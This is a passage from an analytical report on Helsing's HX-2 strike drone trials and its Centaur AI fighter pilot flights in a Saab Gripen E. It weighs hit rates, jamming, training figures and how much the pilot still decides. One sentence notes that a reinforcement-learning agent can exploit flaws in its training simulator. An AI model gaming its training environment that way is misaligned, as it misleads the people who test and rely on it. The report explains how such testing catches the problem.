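The HX-2 has done far better away from the front. Helsing says it achieved hit rates at or close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. UAS Vision reported that at an earlier briefing Köhler declined to confirm the German and Kenyan tests and said only that soldiers in several countries had tested the drone successfully.

In the German test of October 2025, Helsing's drones hit their targets 17 times, according to The Trumpet's *Germany Wants 12,000 Kamikaze Drones*, which relays reports from Bild and the Financial Times. Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that General Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces, later put the probability of a hit in recent tests at more than 90%. If he meant the same test, the drones missed at most once. Breuer was defending a purchase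 that his forces wanted to make, though he was not selling the drone.

Not every drone passed these tests. Stark's Virtus missed on both attempts in Germany and both in Kenya, according to The Jerusalem Post.

American soldiers tried the HX-2 in 2026 during Project Flytrap, a US Army exercise in Lithuania focused mainly on defence against drones. They hit the target in 15 of 17 engagements (88%) and narrowly missed in the other two, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026). The organisers collected data on more than 20 systems in a standard format, which makes this a better test than a company demonstration. The news site Axios made the result public, and a Helsing representative confirmed that the trial had gone well, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*.

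Five hits in 14 and 15 in 17 are small samples, but chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time. Helsing probably improved the drone between the two, and the exercise was probably easier than the front. On a range, the organisers know there is a target to find, they can wait for good weather, and nobody is trying to kill the crew. The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributed to the gap.

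### Portugal, and two kinds of jamming

The European Defence Agency, an EU body that helps member states develop military equipment, ran its own trial in Portugal in autumn 2026. Helsing was one of five companies that qualified through a paper-based first round, according to the agency's *Sentinel Strike Challenge* (2026). The agency planned a week of acceptance checks, then two weeks of trials at the Santa Margarida training area to assess the whole mission, from planning and launch to finding the target, hitting it and checking the damage. Up to €1.8 million in prizes was available for this stage.

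Helsing told Rozouvan that the HX-2 completed three weeks of testing with a "100% strike rate", including against moving targets. It did not say how many drones it flew. The contest was for munitions with a range of up to 40 kilometres, so the result does not show how the HX-2 performs at the 100 kilometres that Helsing advertises. The agency expects to announce the winners in January or February 2027. Its rules allow it to publish the winners' names and prize money, but the scores may never become public.

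According to Helsing, jamming blocked all of the drone's satellite navigation throughout the test, including on the approach and at the target. This is an achievement if the agency confirms it. But a jammer can also disrupt the link that carries video to the crew and commands to the drone, and the HX-2's map-based navigation cannot replace that link.

Bloomberg's sources complained about the operator link, while Helsing's account of Portugal, as Rozouvan reports it, covers only GNSS. A perfect score in Portugal could therefore be accurate even if the complaint from Ukraine is also true. Black did not specify which kind of jamming he meant.

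Many Ukrainian drones connect to their operators through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which Russia jams around the city of Donetsk. The HX-2 uses its own radio link, and the industry source who spoke to Rozouvan said that some Ukrainian units praise it for hitting targets in that area that other drones can't reach. SpaceX also limits the speed of moving terminals, to about 160 km/h according to 24 Канал, which is well below the HX-2's top speed.

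The HX-2 doesn't use Starlink, so Ukraine can fly it without being subject to SpaceX's rules or to jammers built to block Starlink. The drone's own link could still be jammed. Helsing has not disclosed the link's characteristics, and Russia has a reason to study them now that it is recovering wrecked HX-2s.

### The German tests of November 2026

The HX-2 flew against hard targets with live warheads at the German army's test centre in Meppen in the week of 9 November 2026. According to Höller, the procurement office announced that both the HX-2 and Stark's Virtus had passed, but did not disclose the number of shots or the success rate. He places both drones' trials in that week, but according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026), Virtus had already completed this stage at the end of August.

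This is the only trial whose published accounts clearly describe a test of the warhead as well as the aim. A drone can hit a tank squarely and still do little damage if its warhead doesn't go off properly. But the army tested only the end of the mission, from the approach to the explosion, and not whether the HX-2 can fly 100 kilometres without GNSS, find a target on its own or keep its link under jamming. Without a shot count, "passed" could mean three hits out of three or 18 out of 20.

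The HX-2 has not yet completed qualification, and the series order depends on it. The army still has to establish that all parts of the system work together. Virtus is at the same stage, and Rheinmetall's FV-014 will follow later because Germany bought it later, according to Großwald.

The German army took both drones to an exercise in Lithuania, on 22 November according to Колиниченко (2026), *ВС Германии провели испытания дронов Helsing и Stark на учениях в Литве*, a Russian state media report citing Reuters. It was the first time German troops had practised using them tactically. InternetUA's *Зі штучним інтелектом. Німецька армія випробовувала у Литві два нові види безпілотників-камікадзе* (2026) reports that the drones carried inert warheads and hit targets representing battle tanks at the Rūdninkai range, near the Belarusian border. The exercise as a whole included electronic warfare,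 but no public report confirms that either drone withstood heavy jamming there.

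## Centaur's flights in the Gripen E

Centaur, Helsing's AI pilot for fighter jets, has to defeat opponents that can return fire. Helsing began developing it in 2023. The company announced the project in June 2024, offering Centaur for both existing jets and future uncrewed aircraft (Helsing, 2024). Most of what outsiders know about its abilities comes from Helsing's and Saab's own accounts of three test flights in Sweden in 2025.

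### How Centaur fights and learns

Centaur's first speciality is beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat, in which pilots are too far apart to see each other and rely on sensors and long-range missiles. The timing of a shot matters because a missile loses speed on a long flight, so a distant target can often escape by turning and flying away. A shot from closer in is harder to escape, but by then the opponent can fire too. After firing, the pilot usually has to keep the radar on the target for a while to guide the missile, which limits how sharply the aircraft can turn away. Nearly everything a pilot knows about the opponent at that distance comes from instruments, so software can work from the same information.

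Helsing trains Centaur by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the agent is rewarded for winning simulated duels. An untrained agent flies almost at random. As it fights, the training program adjusts the neural network that chooses its actions, making moves that tend to lead to wins more likely. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Centaur trains against itself. This method, called self-play, needs no recordings of human pilots, and the opponent improves as the agent does. Its weakness is that the agent mostly meets opponents that fly the way it does, and a human may try something that no copy of Centaur ever tried.

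Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, described the system in a set of slides in October 2025. Nilsson, in *AI on wings*, lists these inputs:

- data from the aircraft's own sensors, such as its radar
- a combined picture of the situation, for example from an airborne radar aircraft
- the mission plan and the rules of engagement, which define when a pilot may use weapons
- tasks from commanders

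Centaur's outputs are manoeuvres, communication with other aircraft and commands to engage targets, which means that Helsing designed it to use weapons. In the Swedish flights, however, it only signalled to the pilot when to fire.

### Thirty years of practice a week

Helsing and Saab worked in weekly cycles. Helsing trained a new version of Centaur for three to four days, running many simulations at once to give it about 30 years of virtual experience. Saab then installed that version in its own test environment, such as a Gripen simulator, checked how well it flew and reported the findings to Helsing. An agent can learn to exploit a mistake in the simulator that trained it, such as unrealistic physics. Testing the agent in a different simulator, where the trick may fail, can reveal the problem before it flies a real jet.

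Published figures for the total amount of training vary widely. GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* cites Helsing's website for a figure of more than 500,000 flight hours. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice-president for AI, told reporters that the agent used in the third flight had flown the equivalent of about 50 years in a few hours of training. Stephanie Lingemann, who runs Helsing's work on aircraft, told the Financial Times that the figure was one million hours in 72 hours, according to ZME Science.

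| Source of the figure | Training | Years of non-stop flight | Speed compared with real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing's website | Over 500,000 hours | 57 | Not given |
| Bordes | About 50 years in "a few hours" | 50 | About 90,000 times, if "a few" means five |
| Saab's slides | About 30 years in 3 to 4 days | 30 | About 3,000 times |
| Lingemann | 1 million hours in 72 hours | 114 | About 14,000 times |

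The first two totals agree if a year means 8,760 hours in the air. Bordes spoke of "pilot years", but a fighter pilot flies perhaps 200 hours a year, and at that rate 500,000 hours would take 2,500 years. The speeds are harder to reconcile. Helsing may have used more computers for some runs than for others, or Bordes may have meant only part of the training. The figure on Saab's slide is the most believable because it describes a weekly routine. It is also closest to the speed Saab has given for training its own agents on ordinary processors, about 1,200 times real time.

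None of these figures measures how well Centaur fights. If a duel lasts ten minutes, 500,000 hours amount to three million duels, but only in situations the simulator can produce.

### Project Beyond

The flights were part of Project Beyond, which Saab and Helsing announced in Berlin on 6 November 2024 (Jennings, 2024, *Saab, Helsing partner to get AI on Gripen E combat aircraft*). The Swedish defence procurement agency, FMV, paid for the whole project as part of its studies for a future fighter.

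Nilsson's slides give two goals for Project Beyond. The main one was to develop an AI agent in less than six months, test it in the Gripen simulators and fly it in an ordinary production aircraft without special computers. The secondary goal was to find out whether such an agent could beat a human in real beyond-visual-range combat.

Work began on 1 January 2025. The slides show a first phase of "learning to fly", then integration from mid-March, and testing and flight clearance from 9 May. The Gripen took off with Centaur on 28 May, less than five months after work began and almost seven months after the November announcement.

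In the basic scenario, two aircraft with missiles fight inside a fixed area, each with support from a radar aircraft outside it. Saab (2025) said that on the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a real Gripen D, an older model with a human pilot. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and switched off the command-and-control data for some duels. Without that data an agent has to rely more on its own sensors, as it would if an enemy jammed the link or shot down the radar aircraft. Saab did not say whether Centaur did worse in those duels.

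Centaur steered the Gripen E and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The missiles were simulated, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Helsing (2025) said a safety pilot could take back control at any time. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer, was one of the pilots. He said Centaur used the aircraft's full range of manoeuvres without exceeding its limits, and sometimes pretended to fire a missile before attacking again, according to Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025).

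Press accounts of the flights disagree. Army Recognition put two on 28 May and one on 3 June, which fits the two dates Helsing gave, whereas Felstead put all three on 28 May. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) reported that the first two took place "via a simulator" and that in the third a pilot carried out Centaur's commands. But Saab and Helsing both describe three real flights in which Centaur controlled the aircraft. Saab mentioned a real Gripen D only for the third flight, so perhaps only the opponent was simulated in the first two.

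### "50/50…in May"

Saab did not name a winner in its June announcement. Four months later, Nilsson answered the question "Who won?" in the slides with "50/50…in May". On the next line, Nilsson asked how things would stand "today", after another 150 years of training, which at 30 years a week would be five more versions of Centaur.

An even score would be impressive for an agent that had started learning the aircraft in January, and it fits Helsing's claim of "human-level" ability. But the result is hard to interpret without the number of duels. At the 95% confidence level, two wins in four would be compatible with a true win rate between 7% and 93%, and ten wins in 20 with a rate between 27% and 73%.

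The month is also odd, because the duels with the Gripen D took place on 3 June. Nilsson may have used "May" loosely for the whole campaign, or meant earlier duels against simulated opponents or in the simulator.

Centaur's Gripen E has a more modern radar than the human pilot's Gripen D, so Centaur may have owed some of its wins to better equipment, unless Saab adjusted for that. A computer must also have decided which of the simulated missiles hit. If it used the same missile model as Centaur's training, Centaur had practised under the same scoring rules for decades of virtual time. The human pilot had other disadvantages, including physical strain, but also had years of experience with real aircraft.

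Wandt said it is "not a given" any more that a pilot will beat an AI-supported opponent. Some pilots still have a chance, he told reporters, but "that will change fast". He is one of the few people who have flown with Centaur, but he is also an executive of a company that owns part of Helsing.

### How much of a first it was

Nilsson's slides describe the flight of 28 May as the world's first with AI in "a fully certified series aircraft" in controlled airspace. Each qualifier matters, because an AI had already flown a fighter against a human. TWZ reports that in September 2023 the US Air Force let AI fly its X-62A, an F-16 rebuilt for experiments, in a close-range mock dogfight against a crewed F-16. The X-62A had a pilot on board in case something went wrong.

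Saab and Helsing's achievement was to do this in a production fighter and outside a military test range. The Gripen E separates its mission software from its flight-critical software. Donald (2025), in *Sweden Demonstrates Artificial Intelligence in Gripen E Air Combat Trials*, explains that engineers can therefore add a program like Centaur without repeating expensive clearance tests. A new version can fly within days. This is an advantage for an air force that wants to keep updating its AI, although it comes more from the Gripen's design than from Centaur.

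Sources disagree on whether the Gripen E used for the flights was a test aircraft. Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, insisted that it was not. But Jennings, in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*, calls it a "testbed", and AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) calls it a trials aircraft. Both descriptions can be right if Saab uses this jet for trials but equips it like the ones it delivers.

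According to AIN, Saab revealed in November 2026 that it had been testing its own AI agents aboard the Gripen E for around two years. Those tests would then have begun in late 2024, about half a year before Centaur's flights, which raises another question about the claim. The claim still holds if Saab's first agents only advised the pilot on tasks such as assessing bomb damage and did not steer the aircraft.

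### What the pilot still decides

In the 2025 flights, the pilot decided when to switch Centaur on, whether to fire and when to take back control. Centaur decided everything else, including how to approach the opponent and when a shot was worthwhile. According to Saab, Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", while Helsing used stronger wording and wrote that it "gave fire commands to the pilot".

Segertoft said that the pilot remains the commander of the aircraft and that Centaur leaves more "free brain power" for other things. This is a good argument for the arrangement, because a pilot who doesn't have to fly the aircraft and work out missile ranges can focus more on whether the target is the right one.

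However, the pilot makes that decision late, after Centaur has brought the aircraft to a point where firing makes sense. A pilot who refuses may be left close to an armed opponent with no plan. Hesitating is also dangerous, because two jets flying towards each other at 1,000 km/h each get 5.5 kilometres closer every ten seconds. The operator of an HX-2, who approves a target before the drone attacks, can refuse without risking his life.

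The pilot can't check the target by looking at it, either. Centaur and the pilot depend on the same sensors, so if an airliner is mislabeled as a bomber, the pilot sees the same wrong label. Human approval helps only if the pilot has information that Centaur lacks, such as a radio warning, or notices that the sensor picture makes no sense. Researchers could measure how often pilots catch such errors by giving them some wrong cues in a simulator and counting how many shots they refuse. Saab and Helsing mention no such test in their accounts of the flights.

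Saab expects people to become less involved in individual shots. In the slides, Nilsson predicts "agentic warfare", in which AI agents connect the work of different units and people stay in the loop "on a higher abstraction level". A commander might then approve a plan for a group of aircraft instead of approving each missile launch.

### Centaur since the first flights

Saab announced more flights for the rest of 2025, and Felstead reported that they might include two aircraft on each side. The companies have said little about Centaur's flights since then. In November 2026, AIN reported only that the companies were still developing Centaur together.

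Saab now has AI agents that compete with Centaur. *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026), which relies on Saab's press material, reports that one of them has controlled a Gripen E in BVR scenarios. Saab trains the agents in what it calls the AI Fighter Pilot Academy and has access to a new Swedish computing centre with 1,152 Nvidia AI chips. Nilsson told journalists that the agents are ready for operational use and that the Swedish air force could adopt them within months or a few years. Saab still wants the Gripen to run other companies' agents, but Helsing can no longer count on being its main supplier of AI pilots.

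Helsing's most recent public success with Centaur was in September 2026, when it showed Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, several simulated air battles in Munich. *KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Centaur several times beat a former German military pilot with long experience as a test pilot and a former Mexican air force pilot. *The AI Fighter Pilot Wins* (The Times, 2025) describes a similar demonstration a year earlier, in which Helsing's AI beat two professional pilots within five minutes.

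These wins add little to the evidence from Sweden. According to Nilsson's slides, it was already known when Project Beyond began that Helsing could beat humans in simulation, and the open question was whether it could do so in the air. Helsing also organised the demonstration for a politician, and the published account omits how many battles the pilots fought and whether they won any.

Robert Fink, Helsing's technology chief, said at the event that the company now generates artificial training environments in which users choose the terrain, time of day and visibility, so training no longer depends on real military recordings. This makes it easier to practise rare situations, but errors in a generated environment can go unnoticed until the aircraft flies.

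Helsing plans to use Centaur in the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat jet it is developing at Grob. The jet is 11 metres long, weighs four tonnes and will fly at just under the speed of sound. Jennings says in *Helsing reveals CA-1 Europa autonomous UCAV* that it will carry weapons in an internal bay and can operate alone or in a swarm. Reil told The Times that it would cost "a fraction" of the $70 million to $100 million for a crewed fighter. Helsing unveiled a full-size model in September 2025, and the first flight is due in 2027.

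Success in the Gripen would not carry over directly to the CA-1. aero.de's *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* (2026) describes the CA-1 as a jet for attacking ground targets, whereas the published Gripen duels were all against another aircraft. Centaur would need new training for ground attack, and the CA-1 will have no safety pilot to take over if Centaur makes a mistake.

The CA-1 will have nobody on board to approve a shot, so any approval has to come over a radio link that an enemy can jam. Reil has promised that there will always be "a human in the loop" when the CA-1 selects targets. But Brünjes, speaking about Helsing's drones in 2025, wanted a human to decide in Ukraine and said that in a full-scale war with Russia or China "it's a different question".
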